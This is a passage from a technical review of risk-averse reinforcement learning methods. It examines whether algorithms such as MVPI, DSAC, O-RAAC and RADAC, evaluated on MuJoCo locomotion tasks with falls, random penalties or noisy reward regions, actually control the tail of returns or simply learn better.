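The pattern fits their explanation, but HalfCheetah differs from the other two robots in more than its termination rule. Training the same robot with and without the rule would be a cleaner test. The appendix plots average returns and counts of falls, but no quantile or CVaR of the return. Since fewer falls raise the mean as well as the tail, we can't tell from these results whether the gains come from tail control or better learning.

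The main experiments report percentiles of a cost that counts each fall as 1. A fall ends the episode, so each episode has a cost of 0 or 1, and a percentile shows only whether falls are more or less frequent than some threshold. SHAPO lowered the 95th percentile on Ant. On Walker2d that percentile stayed near 1 because falls remained fairly common during training, so Mani and colleagues used the 80th instead. Neither percentile shows how early in an episode the falls happened.

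### Penalising variance at each step

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach and penalised variance. Their method, MVPI, uses a measure that Bisi and colleagues had introduced the same year. Let R be the reward at one randomly chosen step, with earlier steps more likely because of discounting. The objective is

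$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bisi and colleagues proved that the variance of the discounted return is at most Var(R)/(1 − γ)², so reducing the variance of single rewards lowers a ceiling on the variance of the return.

This ceiling can equal the variance of the return or be far above it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step in half of its episodes and 3 points per step in the other half. With γ = 0.99, its return is 100 or 300, which has a variance of 10,000. The variance of R is 1, so the ceiling is also 10,000. Another robot has an uneven gait and alternates between 1 and 3 points within every episode. Its R has nearly the same variance, so the ceiling is still close to 10,000, but its return is identical every time. The penalty is therefore almost the same for both robots, even though only the first has a return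 that varies.

The objective is awkward to optimise because the penalty at each step depends on the average reward of the policy that is still in training. Zhang and colleagues remove this dependence with the identity (E[R])² = max_y (2yE[R] − y²), which replaces the squared average with a separate number y. MVPI then alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to the average reward per step under the current policy.
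2. Hold y fixed and train an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm on the altered reward r̂ = r − λr² + 2λry.

If the second step finds the best policy for the altered reward, no round lowers the objective. The practical version uses TD3, a risk-neutral algorithm that learns a deterministic policy and reuses stored experience. It sets y to the average of the latest 10,000 rewards and makes one ordinary TD3 update at a time.

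The altered reward can be written as r − λ(r − y)² + λy². The term −λ(r − y)² penalises rewards above the current average y as well as those below it. With λ = 1, the altered reward is highest when r is half a point above y, and a step that earns more than one point above y gets a lower altered reward than a step that earns exactly y. The agent can still speed up, because y rises as its rewards improve.

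The last term, λy², is the same at every step and would make no difference if episodes never ended. When falls end episodes, it gives the robot extra reward for staying upright. With y = 3 and λ = 1, each step earns 12 altered points in the slower Hopper gait and 12.16 in the faster one. After allowing for falls, the slower gait collects about 12,000 points per episode and the faster one about 11,550, so the preference reverses in favor of the slower gait. Some of MVPI's benefit on tasks with falls may therefore come from this survival bonus, which one could add to TD3 without considering variance.

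### The gains in variance and their price

Zhang and colleagues tested MVPI on eight MuJoCo tasks. Since the simulator is deterministic, they modified the tasks by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action. They trained each agent ten times, for a million steps each time, and ran 100 test episodes per trained agent. Older methods that penalised the variance of the whole return learned almost nothing, apart from one that did reasonably well on Reacher, a robot-arm task. Plain TD3 had the best average returns overall, as expected of a risk-neutral method.

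The table compares MVPI with TD3 on the five locomotion tasks at λ = 1. The first two columns of figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from the first two.

| Task | Change in mean | Change in variance | Change in variance from shrinking all returns equally | Break-even spread for CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | −69% | 29% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | −80% | 48% |
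| Ant | −53% | −96% | −78% | 38% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | −6% | 4% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | −4% | 4% |

Variance scales with the square of the returns, so halving a robot's return in every episode cuts the variance to a quarter without making returns any steadier relative to their mean. On Walker2d, lower returns would account for most of the reduction in variance. On HalfCheetah and Ant, MVPI did make returns steadier relative to their mean, but average return fell by about half. MVPI did much better on Hopper and Swimmer, where it greatly reduced variance with almost no loss of average return.

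The last column gives a rough idea of the effect on the lower tail. If returns were normally distributed, CVaR at 0.1, the average of the worst tenth of returns, would be the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. MVPI would then have the better CVaR on HalfCheetah only if the standard deviation of TD3's returns was more than 29% of their mean. On Hopper, the threshold would be 4%. However, the returns of robots that fall are far from normal. Zhang and colleagues report relative changes in mean and variance but no quantiles or CVaR, so it is unknown whether MVPI improved the lower tail.

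MVPI can make a robot slower even when nothing is risky. Suppose the robot earns nothing for 100 steps while it gets up to speed, then v points per step for the remaining 900. Every episode is identical, so the return has no variance. But if all steps count equally, R has a mean of 0.9v and a variance of 0.09v². With λ = 1, the objective is 2.25 at v = 5 and zero at v = 10. The slower robot scores higher, even though it returns 4,500 per episode and the faster one returns 9,000, because the faster robot's rewards change more as it accelerates.

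The paper's main risk-aware score, the mean return minus λ times the variance of the return, has a similar bias because the variance outweighs the mean when returns are in the thousands. At λ = 1, a running Hopper with a mean return of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 300 would score −87,000. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode, earning one point per step, would score +1,000.

On HalfCheetah, the comparison method TRVO, a version of Bisi and colleagues' algorithm, had a mean return 87% lower than TD3's but a risk-aware score 92% better. Its returns also varied more relative to their mean than TD3's did. A better score can therefore come with less steady returns, so MVPI's advantage over TD3 on this score in six of the eight tasks is weaker evidence of risk control than it sounds.

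The strength of the penalty also matters. At λ = 2, MVPI lost between 63% and 66% of the mean on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. At λ = 0.5, its mean on Hopper was 27% higher than TD3's and its variance was 93% lower. As with IQN's gains on Asterix, the higher mean suggests that the risk-neutral agent had not found its own best policy, so the Hopper result doesn't isolate an effect of risk aversion.

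### Risk-sensitive distributional soft actor-critic

Ma and colleagues' distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), from 2020, predicts the distribution of returns instead of penalising variance. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that pays the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. *Exploration with Multi-Sample Target Values for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives DSAC's training target as

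$$R(s,a) + \gamma\left[Z(s',a') - \eta \log \pi(a'\mid s')\right],$$

where Z is the random future return, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and η is the weight of the bonus. DSAC trains two critics to predict quantiles of this quantity and uses the lower of their two estimates at each quantile. The risk-neutral version improves its policy using the mean of the distribution. For a risk-sensitive policy, DSAC applies a distortion function, as *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) explains.

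This makes the predicted tail hard to interpret on the ordinary running tasks. The prediction includes the bonus for unpredictability, which is not part of the task's reward. With η at 0.2, an action with a probability density of 0.1 adds 0.46 points, while a step of the slower Hopper gait earns 3 points. The simulator adds no randomness, so much of the predicted spread must come from the agent's own action noise, which a risk-averse agent can reduce. The agent could also learn gaits that work despite the noise, which would be useful on a real robot with imprecise motors.

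DSAC also adds another kind of caution by taking the lower of two critics' estimates. If the critics predict 200 and 260 for the same quantile, DSAC uses 200. This lowers the estimated value of actions on which the critics disagree, even when the agent is risk-neutral. Lim and Malik's objection to the IQN rule also applies to DSAC, since the distortion applies only to future return.

*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* calls DSAC's risk-sensitive results in several simulated environments promising, but notes that each trained agent learns only one risk setting. The paper's own version, designed for navigation, learns a range of risk settings at once. Later work used DSAC as a baseline on running tasks with random penalties.

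*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023) describes a different algorithm that is also called DSAC. It learns a normal distribution of returns to estimate the average return more accurately. A good MuJoCo score for "DSAC" may therefore have nothing to do with risk aversion.

### When the tail belongs to the policy updates

The word "tail" can mislead in the same way. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) controls a tail on both MuJoCo and Atari, but it is a tail of policy updates. PPO trains a new policy on data collected with an old one, and weights each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15, this ratio is 1.5. A few very large ratios can dominate an update and make it unreliable, so PPO limits the benefit of moving a ratio outside a fixed range, usually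 0.8 to 1.2.

Ordered Policy Optimization (OPO) sorts the ratios in each small batch of data. For the most extreme ones, it replaces the fixed range with separate targets from a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution. The parameter k sets how heavy the tail is, and the ratios have finite variance when k is below 0.5. Cho and Xu set it to 0.33. In a group of 256 actions that turned out better than expected, OPO adjusts the 48 largest ratios, using targets that can range from about 1.2 to 2.3.

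They also fitted k to the ratios that plain PPO produced during training and found 0.963 on Ant and 0.465 on HalfCheetah. These values describe how sharply the probabilities of a few actions changed between policies, so Ant's heavy tail does not mean that the robot often fell. Raising OPO's target for k made the fitted tail heavier in all six MuJoCo tasks, so the method controls the tail as intended.

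The performance scores measure average returns, not how badly a trained agent does in its worst episodes. On MuJoCo, Cho and Xu trained each agent five times, averaged its returns over the last 10% of training, and kept the better result from two network sizes. They combined scores across tasks into several summary measures, and OPO was among the strongest methods on these. One measure was the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so it is robust to outliers but leaves out the worst results. On 42 Atari games, with three training runs each, OPO's median improvement over PPO was 62.6%, compared with 49.0% for a rival method called SPO.

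The study's HalfCheetah results show why consistency is a poor way to judge an agent. At k = 0.33, the mean return was 5,240 points, with a standard deviation of 1,971 across training runs. At k = 0.70, the standard deviation was only 67, but the robots were slow, with a mean return of 2,005.

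## Locomotion with random penalties for speed and tilt

*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) made the running tasks riskier by adding random penalties for high speed and steep tilt to the rewards. It did not change the robots' bodies or the physics. Later researchers reused these tasks, often with changes, under the name Stochastic MuJoCo.

### The penalties

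On HalfCheetah, the reward at step t becomes

$$R_t = \bar r_t - 70 \cdot \mathbb{1}[v > \bar v] \cdot B_{0.1},$$

where r̄ is the ordinary reward, v is the forward speed, v̄ is a speed limit, and B is a random draw that equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At every step above the limit, the cheetah has a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 points. Hopper and Walker2d run the same risk when the torso tilts too far in either direction, and a tilt of twice the limit counts as a fall.

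| Task | Risky state | Points lost, with probability 0.1 | Episode ends early | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| HalfCheetah, medium data | speed above 4 | 70 | never | 200 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | speed above 10 | 70 | never | 200 |
| Walker2d | tilt above 0.5 radians (29°) | 30 | tilt above 1.0 | 500 |
| Hopper | tilt above 0.1 radians (6°) | 50 | tilt above 0.2 | 500 |

The "medium" and "expert" datasets come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs. A partly trained agent produced the medium data, and a fully trained agent produced the expert data. All learning is offline, meaning it uses only these records.

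Armengol Urpí and colleagues intend the HalfCheetah penalty to represent a rare catastrophe, the robot breaking. In the simulation, however, the penalty does not damage the robot, which keeps running at the same speed and may lose another 70 points at the next step.

### How O-RAAC learns from recorded runs

The offline risk-averse actor-critic algorithm (O-RAAC) has three parts. The first is a distributional critic, an IQN that takes the action as an extra input so that it can handle continuous torques. The second is the actor, which chooses the torques. During training, the actor estimates CVaR at 0.1 by averaging the critic's predictions at eight random fractions between 0 and 0.1. It then uses the gradient of that average to find how to change the torques to raise it.

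The third part, an imitation component, addresses a difficulty of offline learning. The critic's training target includes its own prediction for the action that the actor would take next. If the dataset holds no similar action, no recorded reward ever corrects that prediction, and the actor drifts towards actions that the critic overrates. O-RAAC therefore trains a generative network, a variational autoencoder, to produce an action b like those recorded in similar states. The actor may only adjust it:

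$$\pi(s) = b + \lambda\,\xi(s,b),$$

where ξ is the learned adjustment and λ scales it. With λ near 0, the robot copies the data and inherits its poor lower tail. With λ near 1, it takes actions that the critic cannot judge. Armengol Urpí and colleagues mostly used 0.25, and 0.5 for HalfCheetah on medium data.

The actor's objective depends only on the tail of the future return, so it follows the IQN rule that Lim and Malik criticised. Armengol Urpí and colleagues justify ignoring past rewards by citing a theorem by Ruszczyński about risk measures that are reapplied at each step. But they evaluate the trained robots by static CVaR, which is computed over whole episodes.

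The first test, which left out the imitation part of the method, used a simulated car that has to cover a short distance quickly. The car loses 10 points per step, earns 370 on arrival, and has a 20% chance of losing another 25 at every step above a speed limit. The risk-averse car stayed under the limit and arrived after 33 steps, and its mean return and CVaR at 0.1 were both 48.0. A risk-neutral car accelerated all the way and arrived after 24 steps, 13 of them over the limit, with a mean of 79.8 and a CVaR of 15.6. Arriving nine steps earlier saves 90 points, while the expected penalties come to about 65. Speeding therefore raises the mean but lowers the CVaR, so an agent has to choose between them, unlike in the robot tasks.

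### The 2021 results

The most informative comparison is with O-D4PG, which has the same distributional critic and imitation component but maximises the mean. BEAR is a risk-neutral offline algorithm with a different design. Each cell gives CVaR at 0.1, followed by the mean.

| Dataset | O-RAAC | O-D4PG | BEAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 / 331 | 66 / 341 | 15 / 312 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 / 1,180 | 556 / 1,010 | 44 / 557 |
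| Walker2d, medium | 751 / 1,282 | 31 / 308 | 517 / 1,318 |
| Walker2d, expert | 1,172 / 2,006 | 773 / 1,870 | 1,017 / 1,783 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416 / 1,482 | 1,008 / 1,098 | 1,252 / 1,575 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 / 1,385 | 606 / 783 | 852 / 1,180 |

O-RAAC had the best CVaR on all six datasets. On the medium HalfCheetah dataset, its mean return was 10 points lower than O-D4PG's, but its CVaR was 148 points higher, which is the trade-off a risk-averse agent is supposed to make. O-RAAC also had a lower mean return but a higher CVaR than BEAR on the medium Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

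On the other five datasets, O-RAAC also beat O-D4PG on the mean, sometimes by a large margin. With medium data, O-D4PG's Walker2d fell after 249 steps on average, so it had not learned to walk well. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute part of O-RAAC's higher means to longer episodes, which give the robot more time to collect rewards. They add that episode length cannot be the whole reason, because BEAR's episodes on the expert Walker2d data lasted longer than O-RAAC's but had lower returns. On the expert HalfCheetah data, the 39-point lead in CVaR is small compared with the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 191 for O-RAAC and 263 for O-D4PG.

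They also trained O-RAAC for CVaR at 0.25 and then measured CVaR at 0.1. On HalfCheetah, this scored higher than training at 0.1, with 252 instead of 214 on medium data and 695 instead of 595 on expert data. The HalfCheetah runs also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 34 instead of 191 on expert data. On Hopper and Walker2d, training at 0.25 did clearly worse. An agent that optimised CVaR at 0.1 perfectly would score at least as high on that measure as one trained at 0.25, so the HalfCheetah gain points to imperfect optimisation. One likely reason is that a critic learns the extreme quantiles from few examples, so a strict risk level gives the actor a noisy signal.

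### Twenty penalties per episode

If a HalfCheetah stays over the limit for all 200 steps, the number of penalties follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. The chance of finishing without a penalty is 0.9^200, roughly one in 1.4 billion. The cheetah loses 1,400 points on average, with a standard deviation of 297. In the worst tenth of episodes, it loses about 1,940 points from around 28 penalties.

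This robot incurs penalties regularly, and their total varies only slightly between episodes. A rare, catastrophic penalty with the same average could instead deduct 140,000 points in one episode out of a hundred. That would lower CVaR at 0.1 by 14,000 points, compared with 1,940 under the actual rule.

The total is also close to bell-shaped, since it adds up many small independent draws. Its mean and variance are therefore enough to give its CVaR, as in the earlier estimate for MVPI, so learning the whole distribution has little benefit here. Armengol Urpí and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their car task, where at most 13 risky steps are too few to produce a bell shape. They suggest that a rival algorithm that assumes normally distributed returns did badly on the robots because the returns were not normal. This explanation is plausible for robots that fall, but much less so for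 a cheetah that spends most of an episode over its speed limit.

### When the average alone says slow down

At each risky step, HalfCheetah's expected penalty is 0.1 × 70 = 7 points. If we ignore the small deduction for effort, its ordinary reward equals its forward speed. A cheetah that runs steadily at the limit of 4 scores 800 points in 200 steps. One that runs steadily at a higher speed v scores 200(v − 7) on average, which is more than 800 only if v is above 11. Under CVaR at 0.1, the total penalty is 1,940 points, so exceeding the limit gives a better result only if 200v − 1,940 is more than 800, which requires a speed above 13.7.

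The two objectives disagree only between 11 and 13.7. Below that range both favour slowing down to 4, and above it both favour speeding. The agent that generated the medium data was well below the range. Its recorded runs have a mean of 344 after penalties, so even if every step had been over the limit, the cheetah would have earned at most 1,744 points before penalties, or 8.7 per step. A risk-neutral agent that learned properly from this task would obey the limit without taking the tail into account.

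For expert data the speed limit is 10, and the corresponding speeds are 17 and 19.7. The recorded mean of 727 implies at most 10.6 points per step before penalties. By slowing to just below 10, this cheetah would lose about one point of reward per step but avoid seven in penalties. This was also the only setting where Armengol Urpí and colleagues saw the risk-neutral O-D4PG move towards the safe region, which they attribute to the low average return of the recorded behaviour under the new rewards.

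Hopper's expected penalty is 5 points per tilted step. Moghimi and Ku's reference expert earns 1,602 points in up to 500 steps, or about 3.2 per step. At that rate, a tilted step loses 1.8 points on average, so a Hopper that could only hop while tilted would score higher on average by falling immediately. On Walker2d, the expected penalty is 3 points and the expert earns about 3.6 per step, so a tilted step still gains about 0.6. Tilting raises the average return only if it increases Hopper's speed by more than 5 units during those steps, or Walker2d's by more than 3.

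The mean and CVaR are more likely to favor different gaits when one gait tilts only occasionally, though the range of disagreement is still narrow. Suppose that a Hopper tilts too far in 50 of its 500 steps. It loses 250 points to five penalties on average, and 450 points to about nine penalties in the worst tenth of episodes. Compared with a gait that never tilts too far, this one has the better mean if it is more than 0.5 units faster over the whole episode, and the better CVaR if it is more than 0.9 units faster. The two measures therefore favor different gaits only when the extra speed is between 0.5 and 0.9. None of the 2021 results establish that such gaits exist.

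### Later offline tests

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani also tested CODAC, their 2021 offline algorithm, on randomly penalised robots. CODAC has a distributional critic too, but it guards against unfamiliar actions by lowering their predicted returns instead of imitating the data. 1R2R, published by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes in 2023, learns a model of the environment from the records and optimises an iterated risk measure inside that model. Moghimi and Ku object that such models require a lot of computation and that their errors compound over many steps, but they did not include 1R2R in their comparison on these robots.

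Moghimi and Ku reran O-RAAC and CODAC with the original code on the three medium datasets from the O-RAAC project. They normalise returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Converted back into points, O-RAAC's mean on HalfCheetah was about 316, close to the 331 reported in 2021. Its means on Hopper and Walker2d were much lower than in 2021, at 576 compared with 1,482 and 452 compared with 1,282. Its CVaR on HalfCheetah was only 79 points, even though Moghimi and Ku measured it at the more lenient level of 0.2. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Moghimi and Ku also trained O-RAAC on a blend of mean and CVaR, while Armengol Urpí and colleagues had picked the training checkpoint with the best CVaR. Still, O-RAAC's results differ between the two tests by as much as most of the algorithms differ from one another.

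CODAC did even worse, with normalised CVaRs of 14 on HalfCheetah, 26 on Hopper and 3 on Walker2d. TD3BC, a simple risk-neutral method that combines TD3 with imitation, had CVaRs of 43, 57 and 70 on the same three robots, much higher than those of both risk-averse algorithms.

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) changed the test again. It used "medium-expert" data, which mix recordings of a mediocre and a skilled agent, and "medium-replay" data, which come from an agent's training history. For HalfCheetah, it set the limits at 10 and 5 and halved the probability of the penalty to 0.05. This cut the expected penalty from 7 points per step to 3.5, so its returns are not comparable with the earlier ones.

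Their criticism of O-RAAC concerns its adjustment step. When the data contain two distinct ways of running, a shift away from a recorded action can land between them, where neither agent ever acted. Their own agent, RADAC, applies the constraint to its final actions instead. It produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in five steps, a process called diffusion. Its training loss is

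$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \eta\,L_{\text{risk}},$$

where the second term is minus the predicted CVaR at 0.1 and η sets its weight.

Fukazawa and colleagues motivate the constraint with a bound. If scores lie between m and M, and two policies differ in a state by a total variation distance TV (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions), then their CVaRs at level α differ by at most (M − m)/α × TV. Suppose scores range from 0 to 100 and a policy shifts 1% of its probability to new actions. The mean can change by at most 1 point, but CVaR at 0.1 can change by up to 10, so a few strange actions can lower the tail much more than the average.

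On the medium-expert datasets, RADAC took actions unlike any in the data about 1% of the time on each robot. O-RAAC did so 29% of the time on HalfCheetah, 12% on Hopper and 6% on Walker2d. This supports the criticism, but it does not show that these actions caused O-RAAC's lower returns.

In the main comparison, RADAC had the best mean and the best CVaR on all six datasets. Its CVaR on medium-expert HalfCheetah was 805, compared with 754 for FQL, a risk-neutral algorithm, and 743 for O-RAAC. FQL had a better CVaR than O-RAAC on five of the six datasets. In a second test with fixed checkpoints and 1,000-step episodes, RADAC kept its lead in CVaR only on medium-expert HalfCheetah and Hopper.

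The best evidence for tail control comes from a smaller experiment that removed parts of the loss. On medium-replay Walker2d, imitation alone gave a mean of 617 and a CVaR of −96. Adding the risk term lowered the mean to 586 and raised CVaR to 128. A general improvement in running would not easily explain a higher CVaR with a lower mean, but the result comes from only three training runs. On HalfCheetah, the risk term raised both the mean, from 486 to 519, and CVaR, from 270 to 341.

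Another experiment on the same Walker2d data suggests the opposite. Fukazawa and colleagues compared the CVaR objective with Wang's formula and with the curve from psychology that Dabney and colleagues had tried on Atari, this time over 1,000 steps. Training for CVaR produced the worst CVaR of the three, at −395, against −204 for the curve and −52 for Wang's formula. The standard error of the −395 figure is 438, so the order could easily change with more runs. On HalfCheetah, training for CVaR produced by far the best CVaR, at 1,760.

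Fukazawa and colleagues also counted how often agents broke the limits. On medium-expert HalfCheetah, RADAC sometimes earned higher returns with slightly more violations, which they attribute to the penalty being light and not ending the episode. An agent can therefore have the best tail returns in the table even if it breaks the speed limit more often than others.

### Static risk with practice allowed

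Moghimi and Ku also let agents practise on the penalised tasks, with the medium limit of 4 for HalfCheetah. This removes the problem of unfamiliar actions, so the effect of risk aversion is easier to see.

Their algorithm optimises static risk. It adds Bäuerle and Ott's running total and the current discount factor to the observation. Every 500 time steps, it uses the return distribution that the critic predicts at the start of an episode to update a function h, which turns a total return into a score. For CVaR, h is the earlier formula with the target b set to the predicted quantile. Between updates, the algorithm trains the policy to maximise the average of h.

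The robot experiments use a blend of 20% mean and 80% CVaR at 0.2. This blend gives returns in the worst fifth a weight of 4.2 and all other returns a weight of 0.2. Agents with the suffix MC use this blend. AC, unlike TD3, samples its torques at random, and DSAC is Ma and colleagues' algorithm. Each table cell gives the normalised mean, then CVaR at 0.2, averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
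|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TD3-MC, static risk | 97.7 / 93.3 | 101.2 / 99.1 | 97.2 / 93.6 |
| TD3, risk-neutral | 82.2 / 76.4 | 100.1 / 95.3 | 82.3 / 67.0 |
| AC-MC, static risk | 91.6 / 89.1 | 98.7 / 96.8 | 90.4 / 84.8 |
| AC, risk-neutral | 66.9 / 40.4 | 105.2 / 104.6 | 97.2 / 85.1 |
| DSAC-iMC, risk measure at each step | 78.6 / 69.9 | 54.4 / 46.6 | 80.2 / 27.3 |
| DSAC, risk-neutral | 80.9 / 67.6 | 62.2 / 52.9 | 75.6 / 31.0 |

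TD3-MC beats TD3 on both measures on HalfCheetah, but penalties explain very little of its lead. If an agent incurs a 70-point penalty in a fraction q of its episodes, and q is below 0.2, all of those episodes fall in the worst fifth. CVaR at 0.2 is then 70(q/0.2 − q) = 280q points below the mean. For TD3 the gap is 42 points, so q is at most 0.15 and penalties lower its mean by at most about 10 points. TD3-MC's mean is 111 points higher than TD3's. Both agents almost always obeyed the limit, and TD3-MC's lead comes mostly from running better within it.

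AC did exceed the speed limit on HalfCheetah. Its mean is 190 points above its CVaR, a gap that about 37 steps over the limit would produce, with an average loss of 259 points. AC-MC nearly eliminated the gap, and its mean was 177 points higher than AC's. In this case the risk-averse objective did stop the agent from speeding, which had also lowered its mean, as the calculation for speeds below 11 predicts.

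On Hopper, the risk-neutral AC had the best mean and the best CVaR. Its CVaR was only about 10 points below its mean, a gap that one 50-point penalty in every twenty episodes would explain. AC thus learned to avoid the hazard almost entirely, even though its objective ignores risk. On Walker2d, AC-MC had a lower mean than AC and practically the same CVaR, although Moghimi and Ku count it as an improvement over AC.

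### Static risk against a risk measure at each step

Moghimi and Ku confusingly call DSAC-iMC's risk measure "iterative". DSAC-iMC uses the IQN rule, which differs from the iterated measure defined at the start.

For a cheetah that is always over the limit, static CVaR at 0.1 subtracts about 1,940 points over 200 steps, or 9.7 per step. Iterated CVaR at 0.1 subtracts the full 70 points at every step, because the worst tenth of outcomes at each step consists entirely of penalties. The IQN rule, with a discount factor of 0.99, subtracts just under 10 per step. On this task the rule is therefore almost exactly as risk-averse as the static measure, so comparing them can reveal little about the fault that Lim and Malik identified.

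DSAC-iMC had a lower CVaR than plain DSAC on Hopper (46.6 against 52.9), but the standard deviations across runs were 13.9 and 24.4, so chance could explain the difference. Moghimi and Ku suggest that applying a risk measure at each step may have made DSAC-iMC too conservative over a long episode. DSAC-iMC also scored far below TD3-MC, but this is weak evidence about static risk, because plain DSAC already scored 38 points below plain TD3 on Hopper and neither uses a risk measure.

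Moghimi and Ku made a fairer comparison in a trading task, where an agent buys and sells an asset whose price keeps returning to an average. They trained two versions of TD3 that differed only in whether they applied an exponential risk measure to the whole return (static risk) or at each step. The per-step version was more conservative and had lower average returns at higher risk levels. They report a similar advantage for static risk over DSAC in a simulated HIV treatment, but those methods again differ in both the risk measure and the underlying algorithm.

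The advantage faded when Moghimi and Ku optimized static risk in offline learning. They added the same blend to two risk-neutral offline methods, TD3BC and AWAC, on three robots each, and CVaR improved in only three of the six cases. Both methods improved on Walker2d. On Hopper, the blend lowered TD3BC's CVaR from 56.6 to 43.4 and its mean from 68.3 to 54.2. IQL, another risk-neutral method, had the highest CVaR on Hopper, at 67.3. Moghimi and Ku attribute the weak results to the difficulty of estimating the lower quantiles, which the objective weights most but for which an algorithm has fewer data.

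### A higher mean together with a better tail

When a risk-averse agent beats a risk-neutral one on both measures, as TD3-MC did on HalfCheetah, the gain is evidence about learning, for the same reason that IQN's higher scores on Asterix are. The gain may still be useful to an engineer who wants a better robot, but it doesn't show whether the agent would accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome.

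The risk-averse objective could help by strengthening the incentive to avoid penalties. For a cheetah running at 5 with a limit of 4, slowing down to the limit raises the mean by 1,200 points and CVaR at 0.1 by 1,740. A risk-neutral agent would have nearly the same incentive as the risk-averse one if the penalty were 97 points instead of 70, since its expected penalty per risky step would be 9.7. If that agent matched the risk-averse one, the risk-averse objective would have no benefit beyond that of a larger penalty. Another useful control would deduct exactly 7 points at every risky step. This would remove the randomness without changing the mean objective, so any improvement in the risk-neutral agent would show how much the random penalties had been disturbing its training. None of these papers report either control.

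A lower mean with a better tail is stronger evidence, and O-RAAC showed this pattern on the medium HalfCheetah data, where its mean was 331 points and O-D4PG's was 341. But TD3-MC, which could train online under the same limit of 4, reached a mean of about 643 and a CVaR at 0.2 of about 611. The task itself therefore did not force a trade-off between the mean and the tail at the level where O-RAAC and O-D4PG performed. They faced that trade-off because they had to stay close to the recorded runs of a mediocre policy.

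## Tasks with a region of noisy reward

Random penalties lower the average return as well as the tail, so an agent that avoids them may simply be good at its task. To remove this ambiguity, other tests add zero-mean noise to the reward in one part of the space, for example everywhere to the right of a line. The noise doesn't change any policy's average return, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either side. A risk-averse agent should avoid the noisy region, and researchers measure its caution by the share of steps or episodes it spends elsewhere.

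General skill cannot easily explain success on such a task, because a better runner earns no more on average by running left instead of right. Avoiding the noisy region is therefore clearer evidence of risk aversion than improving both the mean and the tail of returns on the penalised tasks. But the agent gives up no average return by avoiding the region, so the test shows only that it prefers the safer side when average returns are equal.

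### Gini deviation and the first noisy regions

This line of tasks goes back to Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, who proposed penalising the Gini deviation of the return. This is half the average gap between the returns of two independent episodes, X₁ and X₂:

$$\mathrm{GD}(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X_1 - X_2|.$$

Squaring the gap inside the average would give the variance. For the ten returns in the opening example, the variance is about 2,009 and the Gini deviation is 18. The Gini deviation is in points rather than squared points, so it does not outweigh the mean when returns are large. Subtracting the variance gave the running Hopper in the earlier example a score of −87,000. If its returns are normally distributed, subtracting the Gini deviation gives it 2,831, well above the motionless robot's 1,000.

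The training algorithm in *An Alternative to Variance* sorts a batch of episodes by return, then updates the policy to raise the mean and reduce the Gini deviation, using good episodes as well as bad ones. But like variance, the Gini deviation does not distinguish high returns from low ones. This is harmless in all of the tasks below because their noise is symmetric.

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) later moved the noisy regions and changed the size of the noise. Luo and Delage (2026) and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) also made both changes. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land without crashing, and in InvertedPendulum, a cart has to keep a pole upright. Positions in the table are horizontal, with zero as the origin.

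| Study | Task | Noisy region | Standard deviation of noise | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Luo and colleagues | LunarLander | right half of the ground | 100 per landing | CVaR at 0.1 |
| Luo and colleagues | InvertedPendulum | above 0.04 | 10 per step | CVaR at 0.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Ant | below −3 | 50 per step | CVaR at 0.2 |
| Luo and Delage | LunarLander | right half of the ground | 100 per landing | CVaR at 0.2 |
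| Luo and Delage | InvertedPendulum | above 0.01 | 10 per step | CVaR at 0.2 |
| Granados and Pacheco | InvertedPendulum | above 0.01 | 1 per step | entropic |
| Granados and Pacheco | HalfCheetah | below −3 | 10 per step | entropic |
| Granados and Pacheco | Swimmer | above 0.5 | 10 per step | entropic |
| Granados and Pacheco | Ant | above 0.5 | 7 per step | entropic |

### The CVaR policy gradient and its faults

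The 2024 and 2026 CVaR studies both try to repair the same algorithm, the CVaR policy gradient that Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. It runs N episodes and estimates how to change the policy's parameters θ from

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R_i \le \hat q_\alpha]\,(R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

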